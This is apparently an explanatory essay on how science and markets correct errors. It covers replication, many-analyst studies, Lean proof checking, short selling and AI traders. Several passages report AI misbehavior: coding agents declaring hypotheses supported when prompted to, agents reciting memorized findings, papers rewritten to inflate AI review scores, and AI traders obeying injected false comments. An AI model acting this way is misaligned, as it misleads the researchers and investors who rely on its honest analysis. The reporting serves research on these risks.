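Using one AI reviewer per paper could also create a monoculture if every conference and journal used the same one, because a paper it misjudged might then be rejected everywhere. Researchers would also gain more from manipulating a shared reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model some papers with their AI reviews and had it rewrite them without doing any new science. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Journals could reduce both risks by using different models and giving human reviewers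 the final decision.

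## Replication, rival analyses and adversarial collaboration

Peer reviewers judge a paper mostly by reading it. After publication, other scientists can test its claims more severely by repeating the study with new data, analyzing the original data in another way, or working with the claim's defenders on an experiment that could prove one side wrong. These tests expose different kinds of error, so a finding can pass one and fail another.

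### Large replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 percent had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. Only 36 percent of the replications found one, and the effects were about half as large on average. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some replications differed too much from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The Many Labs 2 project weakened this objection in 2018 by repeating 28 psychology findings in dozens of laboratories each. Only about half of the findings replicated, and those that failed tended to fail in every laboratory.

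In SCORE, the newest large project, 865 researchers examined nearly 3,900 papers in the social and behavioral sciences, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). The project's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), retested 274 positive claims and found a significant effect in the original pattern for 151 of them, or 55.1 percent.

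The replication rate depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares thirteen ways of judging success, which give rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a typical effect accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in the original studies and about 1 percent in the replications.

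Half of a field's published findings can be wrong even if every researcher is honest. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect half of the real effects and wrongly support 5 percent of the false hypotheses. That gives 50 true findings and 45 false ones, so if journals publish only positive results, nearly half of the 95 published findings are wrong. Replications that never missed a real effect would confirm the 50 true findings and, by chance, about one of the false ones, for a success rate of 54 percent. Real effects can also fail to replicate if they are smaller than the published estimates, which tend to be too high because small studies often reach significance only when chance inflates the effect.

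Repeating a study with the same method cannot reveal an error in the method, as the long-accepted but mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes showed. A failed replication corrects a field only if people hear about it. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that researchers who cited a paper after it had failed to replicate mentioned the failure only 12 percent of the time.

### Many analysts, one dataset

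In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each chooses its own method, including which cases to drop, how to measure the variables and what to adjust for. Often several choices are defensible.

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11 percent lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high. If only one of these teams had published, readers would not have known how much the answer depended on the analyst.

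Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine predictions to test. No two teams analyzed the scans the same way. About 84 percent of teams found support for one prediction and about 6 percent for each of three others, but 21 to 37 percent found support for each of the remaining five. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

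A margin of error normally covers only chance variation in the data. When Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. If the two are equal and independent, a margin of error that covers both would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 times as wide as the one a single team reports.

Some of this spread comes from vague questions. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued in 2021 that the soccer teams had interpreted their question differently, and that a clearer one would have produced more similar answers. This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as an error, but the questions in published studies are often just as vague.

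Analysts' opinions may also affect their results. Breznau and colleagues originally found little connection between the teams' prior beliefs and their results, but a later analysis by George Borjas and Breznau found that results correlated strongly with the teams' views on immigration policy, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) recounts.

### AI analysts

AI agents can now repeat such exercises cheaply. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. They compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, giving each team and each run equal weight.

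| Analysts | Estimates | No significant effect | Significant negative effect | Significant positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 58.5% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 76.8% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| Codex | 359 | 60.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% |

Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex but rarely found a positive effect, so a wider choice of methods did not lead to a wider range of conclusions.

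AI agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams in a test modeled on the finance study. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, which their instructions may have encouraged, while 58 percent of the human teams had calculated relative changes. The agents still disagreed on other choices. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a 4.6 percent fall. Both results can be right if the share price rose.

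The choice of AI model affected which methods the agents used. Of the Claude Sonnet agents, 87 percent measured market efficiency with one statistic, while every Claude Opus agent used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who saw only the Codex results would hardly have known that volume could be measured another way.

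Next, the Claude agents reviewed one another's work. In the human study, peer review had reduced the spread of estimates, but among the agents it made almost no difference. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied their methods. Among agents that moved to the same type of measure, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 percent. But when measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68 percent of those using shares switched to dollars, so the switching seems to have had little to do with which measure was better.

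A user can also push an agent toward a conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had stopped using a fixed rule to decide whether its estimates supported the hypothesis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar effect in 4,946 runs on three datasets. Agents told to look for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor removed many of the worst analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

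It is less clear whether an opinion in the prompt affects an agent's results when nobody asks the agent to support it. An anti-immigration viewpoint in the prompt did not shift the estimates or verdicts of either agent that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. But in *Inference after coding agents*, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found significant positive ones. The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why their results differ. Either way, researchers can guard against this influence by fixing the rule for a verdict in advance and having a separate program apply it.

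### AI-assisted replication

AI agents are already about as good as people at recovering published results from the original data, at least by a loose standard. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that AI reanalyses came within a set distance of the published effect in 65 percent of studies, compared with 66 percent for human reanalyses. The AI estimates tracked the published ones more closely than they tracked the human reanalyses. This could mean that the AI estimates were accurate, but a model may also have read the published paper in training. Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recited the soccer study's findings instead of analyzing its data. One run is also not enough, because *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between runs of the same model with identical settings.

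A more ambitious use is to check how much a published conclusion depends on its authors' choices. Gao and Xiao did this for ten studies from a management journal. One agent listed alternative ways to analyze each study, a second rejected the invalid ones, a third ran the remaining combinations and a fourth checked the code. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten studies and then ran 1,755 alternative analyses, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study.

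The direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. For two of the ten studies, no alternative analysis gave a significant effect in the published direction. The highest share of analyses that did was 78 percent, for one of two outcomes in another study. These percentages are not the probability that a study is right, because near-identical analyses each count once and an analysis that no agent thought of does not count at all. They are more useful for finding which analytic choice most affects the result. In one study, the conclusion held in 58 percent of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that used another definition.

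AI agents can also check one another's experiments. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a population of about ten thousand AI researchers, in which "skeptic" agents compete for computing time to replicate or refute others' results. Skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, and a negative result does not reduce their funding. One group reported that building a language model from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Several groups tested the underlying claim separately and did not all agree. This disagreement is better than a quick false consensus, although agents built on similar models could share a mistake without communicating.

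### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, holders of rival theories design a study together and state in advance what result would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium's study, published in *Nature* in 2025, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Stanislas Dehaene and other supporters of global neuronal workspace theory argue that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and they give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Supporters of Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory argue that consciousness depends on how tightly a network's parts affect one another, and they locate it mainly toward the back of the brain.

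The study went as follows:

1. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the experiment, the rival predictions and how to interpret each outcome. They registered all this publicly before seeing results.
2. The neutral researchers ran the experiment. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds.
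3. They recorded brain activity with three techniques, including electrodes inside the skulls of patients who already had them for medical reasons.
4. They compared the recordings with the predictions.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas held the type of image, but the front held little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
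| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image, and there was generally no second burst at the front |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and back, briefly | Front and back synchronized, but areas at the back did not stay synchronized |

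Each theory therefore failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted. The missing synchronization was the most serious problem for integrated information theory, since connections within a network are central to that theory. The missing second burst was the most serious problem for global workspace theory.

After the consortium presented early results in 2023, but before the paper came out, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiment had tested particular predictions made by some theorists, not the theory's core ideas. Defenders of the theory rejected the label, and the two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and Dehaene both kept defending their theories.

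The letter raised a real difficulty, because a failed prediction counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory implied the prediction. Suppose a neutral observer gives a theory a 50 percent chance of being right. If the predicted result has a 95 percent chance of appearing when the theory is right and a 50 percent chance when it is wrong, its absence multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.50, and the observer's confidence falls to 9 percent. If the 95 percent figure is instead 60 percent, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.50 and confidence falls only to 44 percent. Theorists can therefore avoid most of the loss of confidence by lowering that figure after seeing the results. This would be harder if they had to register the figure in advance along with the prediction.

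Adversarial collaboration has changed minds on narrower questions. Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, but Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as a mediator, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. Kahneman and Killingsworth both had to modify their claims. They had one measurable question and shared data, and neither was defending a general theory of the mind.

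Researchers observing a dispute may be easier to persuade than those whose theories are at stake. Alex McDiarmid and colleagues asked psychologists how large they thought various effects were, before and after large replication projects (*Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, 2021). The psychologists changed their beliefs as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have if they fully trusted the results.

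### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can settle some disputes without persuading anyone. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. Lean is the most popular program for this. A person or an AI writes the proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules and earlier results.

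People used to do this translation by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI 11 days and filled 13 million lines.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. Formalizing the proofs in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would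 have rejected the faulty step.

With a proof checker, readers don't have to trust the author or have experts verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that refers to "natural numbers" is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

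People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "every odd multiple of 4". There are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a one-line proof that uses no facts about primes.

The code may also prove less than the paper does. According to Xena, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

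Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Defining the theorem's terms alone takes about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena reports no known case of anyone claiming to have checked all the crucial definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

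A written proof can be wrong even when its formal version is valid, because an AI that translates the argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof it accompanies. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, but readers who want to learn why the theorem is true cannot rely on the written version.

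The checker can have faults of its own. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that an independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the version in use had a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its programmer had copied that part of Lean's design. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

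Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The original Lean kernel checked that proof, so the two are not fully independent. A second version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

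Any proof checker would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem, so better checkers do not catch this error. Mathematicians could have two teams separately translate an important theorem's statement into Lean, then use Lean to prove the two versions equivalent. This would catch most mistakes that only one team made, provided each team also wrote its own definitions.

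## Trading against the price in stock markets

An investor who sees that a share price is wrong can make money by trading against it, without first persuading an editor or a committee. Scientists may gain little from showing that an accepted finding is wrong. If a share sells for $40 and an investor has good evidence that it is worth $50, they can buy it and wait for the price to rise. Their buying also pushes the price toward $50.

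### How short selling works

Betting that a price is too high is harder for someone who does not own the shares. They can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later:

1. An investor borrows 100 shares that trade at $50 and sells them for $5,000.
2. Six months later the company admits that it overstated its profits, and the price falls to $30.
3. The investor buys 100 shares for $3,000 and returns them to the lender.
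4. The investor keeps the $2,000 difference, minus a fee for borrowing the shares. At 3 percent a year, the fee would be about $75.

If the price rises to $90 instead, the investor loses $4,000 plus the fee. A short seller's losses have no upper limit, because the price can keep rising, whereas a buyer can lose no more than they paid. Unlike an appointed devil's advocate, a short seller loses money if they are wrong. Some short sellers publish their evidence after placing the bet, since they profit when other investors believe it.

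### When pessimists cannot sell

In 1977 Edward Miller argued that if pessimists cannot sell short, the price reflects only the opinions of optimists and of people who already own the shares. Suppose five investors think a share is worth $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14, and their average, $10, is right. Two blocks of shares are for sale, each investor can afford one block, and the sellers get the highest price at which both blocks sell. That price is $12, because two investors are willing to pay it. The share is 20 percent too expensive because the low estimates, which offset the high ones in the average, don't affect the price.

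Now suppose investors can sell short, but the cost and risk deter them unless they expect to gain at least $3 a share. The most pessimistic investor borrows a block and sells it. Three blocks now need buyers, so the price falls to $10, which the investor in the middle is willing to pay. The investor who values the share at $8 does not sell short, because the expected gain is only $2.

If all five investors had valued the share at $10, it would have sold for $10 even without short selling. Miller's argument therefore needs both disagreement and a restriction on short selling. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tested this and found significant overpricing among stocks that met both conditions, but no systematic overpricing among those that met only one.

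Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia objected in 1987 that sensible buyers would know the pessimists were missing and would lower their own estimates to allow for it. Prices would not be too high on average, but they would still be slow to reflect bad news, because some of the people who knew it could not trade on it.

### The bans of 2008 and 2009

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators in many countries banned short selling to stop share prices from falling. Some bans covered all stocks, others covered only financial companies, and several countries had no ban. In *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, Beber and Pagano (2011) used these differences to measure the bans' effects on 16,491 stocks in 30 countries.

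The bans made trading more expensive. The bid-ask spread, the gap between what a buyer pays for a stock and what a seller receives at the same moment, averaged 4.05 percent of the price. It was 1.98 percentage points wider under a full ban on short selling, though much of that increase was due to the crisis itself. When Beber and Pagano looked only at countries whose bans covered just financial stocks, and allowed for each day's general market conditions, the increase was 0.46 points.

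Prices also took longer to reflect news under a ban. If a price reflects news at once, its change in one week does not help predict its change in the next. The data were consistent with this for 53 percent of stocks without a ban but only 39 percent of stocks under one. The delay was greatest when the market was falling, as Diamond and Verrecchia's argument implies.

The bans did not achieve their main aim of supporting prices. Banned stocks did better than exempt ones in the United States, but the US government announced a bank rescue at about the same time. In other countries that banned short selling only for financial stocks, the bans had no detectable benefit. Christopher Cox, who introduced the US ban as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said three months later that its costs "appear to outweigh the benefits."

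Regulators did not choose the banned stocks at random, and banks had unusual problems that autumn. But the spreads of banned stocks and similar exempt stocks moved together until the bans began and then diverged, so the bans probably caused much of the difference.

### How a correct trader can run out of money

Even where short selling is legal, a trader who is right about a price may not be able to afford to wait for it to change. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with two contracts for the same German government bonds, one sold in London for 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt for 245,000. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the contracts are identical, so their prices must eventually meet. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one, and leaves deposits of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, the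 trader gains 5,000 marks.

But the Frankfurt price may first rise to 250,000. The exchange then demands 5,000 marks immediately to cover the loss. A trader who started with 10,000 marks has only 3,500 left after paying the deposits, so they have to close the trade at a loss. They have to do this even though they were right about the prices and the trade is now twice as profitable for anyone who can still afford it.

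Most professional traders also manage other people's money. Their clients often don't understand the strategy and can judge it only by its results, so they may withdraw money after a loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that has invested all its money has this much left after a loss:

money left = starting money × (1 − a × loss)

The parameter a measures how strongly clients react to losses. If a is 1, they leave their remaining money in the fund, and if a is 2, they withdraw another dollar for each dollar lost. Suppose a fund with $100 million buys shares at $80 that are really worth $100, and the price falls to $64. The fund has lost 20 percent, so with a = 2 it has $60 million left. The possible gain on each dollar invested has risen from 25 to 56 percent, but the fund has 40 percent less to invest. Traders who foresee this will bet less at the start.

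The clients may be acting reasonably, because they cannot easily tell whether a loss means that the price has moved further from the stock's true value or that the manager is incompetent.

A short seller's position also grows as it loses money. Someone who shorts 100 shares at $50 owes shares worth $5,000, but if the price rises to $90, those shares are worth $9,000. Many short sellers will then have to buy shares back to limit their risk, which pushes the price even higher. A market therefore corrects small errors more reliably than large ones that are still growing.

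### Wirecard and the case against short sellers

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that staff in the Singapore office of Wirecard, a German payments company, were suspected of falsifying accounts. Wirecard was then one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, and short sellers had been accusing it of misconduct for years. In February BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, saying that swings in its share price threatened confidence in the market. BaFin then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, whom it suspected of market manipulation.

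In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency. For much of the time between the short-selling ban and that admission, the shares had traded above their pre-ban price, so a short seller who was right in February 2019 could have faced large losses for over a year. The ban lasted only two months and did not force anyone to close existing positions, so it probably did not determine how long the fraud lasted. But investors could easily have taken it as a sign that the regulator trusted Wirecard. BaFin had treated an accusation about the company's accounts as a threat to the market, when it could have treated it as a reason to examine them.

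Regulators do have reasons to be wary of short sellers. A short seller can profit by spreading a false rumor. Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke argued in 2008 that a wave of short selling can also damage a healthy bank. If the falling share price leaves the bank with less capital than regulators require, it may have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses then make the pessimists right. Other researchers have found that short selling deepens some sudden price falls that happen without bad news and soon reverse.

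Executives and shareholders can profit from false good news, just as short sellers can profit from false bad news. Regulators can punish both kinds of lies without stopping anyone from trading. They can also require short sellers to disclose large positions. Beber and Pagano found that disclosure rules were associated with bid-ask spreads that were 0.65 percentage points narrower, although other differences between the countries may explain part of this.

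The argument about banks is harder to answer. The short-selling bans of 2008 and 2009 did not support bank shares on average outside the United States, so a general ban is a poor remedy. Those averages do not rule out that a brief ban might save a particular bank from a panic, but that possibility would not justify a ban to protect a company accused of reporting cash it does not have.

### Price bubbles in experimental markets

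In a price bubble, traders push an asset's price far above its true value, and the price usually then crashes. One trader's mistake should not cause a bubble, because others can profit by selling to that trader, so the traders' errors have to be correlated. Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, tested whether a market's ethnic mix affects this correlation. In Southeast Asia and North America, they randomly assigned people trained in business or finance to markets where everyone belonged to the local ethnic majority or markets with at least one minority member. According to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*, the study had 180 participants in groups of six.

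The traders saw who else was in their market, then traded anonymously by computer without talking. All had the information needed to calculate the stock's true value. Prices matched true values 58 percent better in the diverse markets, traders' errors were less correlated, and crashes were milder. In the homogeneous markets, traders were more likely to accept offers far above the true value. Levine and colleagues suggest that people put too much trust in the decisions of others from their own ethnic group. If so, diversity helped by making traders check prices more carefully, rather than by adding information.

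Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, points out that the experiment had no markets made up entirely of minority traders. It therefore cannot separate the effect of mixing traders from the effect of the minority traders themselves, who may have been unusually able. A test before trading found no significant difference in pricing skill between people assigned to the two kinds of market, which makes a difference in ability a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

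The experiment had only about 30 markets. The North American sessions repeated the Southeast Asian ones, but the same team ran both, and no independent replication seems to exist. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) retested 17 claims from similar experiments and confirmed only 3 of the 14 that had originally been significant. One of the claims that failed was that bubbles are smaller when more traders are women (FORRT, *Thar SHE Blows?*). The result on ethnic diversity is plausible, but it needs a larger test by another team.

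### When AI traders make the same trades

Language models can now read news, decide what to trade and place orders, so the errors they share could distort prices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, its recent price movements, and analysts' opinions. They split each trade into a response to the gap and a remainder. For example, if a model usually buys one share for each dollar a stock is underpriced, but buys 30 shares when the gap is $20, the extra 10 shares are a response to something else.

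These extra trades were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The correlation was high enough that averaging the extra trades of any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in those trades.

The evidence that capability causes the correlation is limited. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not 21 independent observations. Less capable models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with any other model.

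Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, and replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the model's share of the traders grew, because the copies agreed on something true. When all the traders were AI, the average remaining error was between $1.33 and $2.10, and it was smallest for the model that traded most heavily against wrong prices.

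In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight comments in every round claiming that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to trade on a lower value. If the stock trades at $100 and the estimate correctly shows $120, a trader who thinks the estimate is 25 percent too high values the stock at $96, and sells when it should buy. Tracking error, the average gap between price and true value, grew with the number of AI traders. When all the traders were AI, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. With neutral comments, all three models always traded in the right direction.

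This was a severe test. The comments were unanimous, and a model that is good at following instructions would be more likely to obey them, so the result may partly reflect obedience rather than poor judgment. The market also had no traders with independent evidence, who could have profited by buying the underpriced stock. Real markets have such traders, though they might run out of money before the price recovers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder test, in which a program wrote fake financial news and improved it based on an AI trader's reactions. About 27 percent of the fake items changed a trade.

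### Why less herding does not mean independent trades

AI traders seem less likely than people to copy one another. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals took turns trading an asset. Each trader had a private clue about the asset's value and could see earlier trades. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four language models. The models made the choice their clue supported 61 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore their own clues because of what others have done, accounted for 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'.

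The models relied too much on their own clues and gave too little weight to earlier trades, which can contain useful information. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, but they were still reluctant. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models also made more unprofitable cascade trades.

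These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because copying is only one way errors can become correlated. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private clue, while Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same false comments. One of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how a shared habit could make traders err together. When red signaled good news and green signaled bad news, the models made very few rational choices, apparently because they had learned the usual meanings of the colors.

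The models in the Federal Reserve experiment were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that language models vary widely as traders and suggested that earlier experiments may have produced calm markets because they tested few kinds of model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders show many of the behavioral patterns of human investors, but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. If their expectations are wrong in the same way, that consistency could make a bubble worse.

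Automatic rules may be a greater danger than shared opinions. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Some agents follow a rule that limits risk by selling when prices swing more widely. For example, an agent with a target of 10 percent for yearly swings would sell half its shares if the swings rose to 20 percent. If many agents do this on the same day, their selling widens the swings and triggers more selling. Something similar happened in the crash of October 1987, when investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with formulas that called for selling as prices fell.

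In Kohli's simulation, most of the clients' agents ran on the same few models, so their opinions were worth only about two independent ones. Spreading clients across more AI companies still had almost no effect on market-wide selling, because the models' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. Three changes to the automation together reduced extreme selling by 63 percent: varying the thresholds in the rules, spreading orders over several days, and limiting the agents' combined trading in a crisis. The finding about spreading clients depends on how the simulated models form opinions. A false report that made every model pessimistic about the whole market could cause market-wide selling, unlike differences of opinion about single stocks.

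### Supervisors and live markets

Supervisors have warned about such risks for several years. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Kohli lists similar warnings from the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the international organization of securities regulators.

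Financial regulators' rules mostly apply to one firm at a time. Ren and colleagues describe European rules that require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records. The European markets regulator also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. In the United States, new guidance on managing the risks of financial models replaced the old standard in April 2026. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving.

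A firm can follow all such rules and still add to a shared error, because it cannot tell from its own tests whether other firms' agents would make the same trade. Ross and colleagues recommend testing how strongly the decisions of different models are correlated. Kohli proposes that supervisors measure the combined buying and selling of AI agents across platforms, which they could do without seeing any client's data. In the simulations, this measure predicted extreme selling much better than the number of AI companies or the correlation between their models' opinions did.

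Nobody yet knows how much AI agents herd in real markets. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost money over a short season. A contest among six models cannot show what happens when thousands of firms use similar ones. The evidence on profits is often incomplete too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies of AI trading systems and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, which can turn an apparent profit into a loss.

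AI may already be affecting real prices slightly. One study that Ren and colleagues cite found that language models' readings of news headlines could predict the next day's share returns, but that the predictions became less useful as more people used such models. We would expect that decline if traders using AI were building news into prices sooner. The evidence is indirect, because other traders may also have become faster. It also concerns ordinary news, not the false reports that caused the damage in the simulations.

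## Prediction markets with human and AI traders

A contract in a prediction market has a fixed date that settles what it is worth. Shares have no such date, so a trader who correctly thinks a share is overpriced may wait years to profit. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70 percent likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. Large exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now allow automated traders, including AI agents.

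### Hanson's market scoring rule

A market on an obscure question may have so few traders that someone who wants to buy finds nobody selling. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this with a program that will always trade, at prices set by a formula. If traders have bought q₁ Yes shares and q₂ No shares, the program calculates:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Buyers pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of one more Yes share is e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

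Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. Buying 10 Yes shares raises C from 69.315 to 74.440, so the shares cost about $5.12, and the price rises to 0.525. A larger b makes the price harder to move. With b at 10, the same purchase would raise the price to 0.73. The operator pays for the traders' information through any losses it makes, which in a two-outcome market that opens at even odds can be at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100.

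Now suppose a trader believes the true probability is 0.70 and finds the price at 0.50.

| Trader buys until the price is | Shares | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
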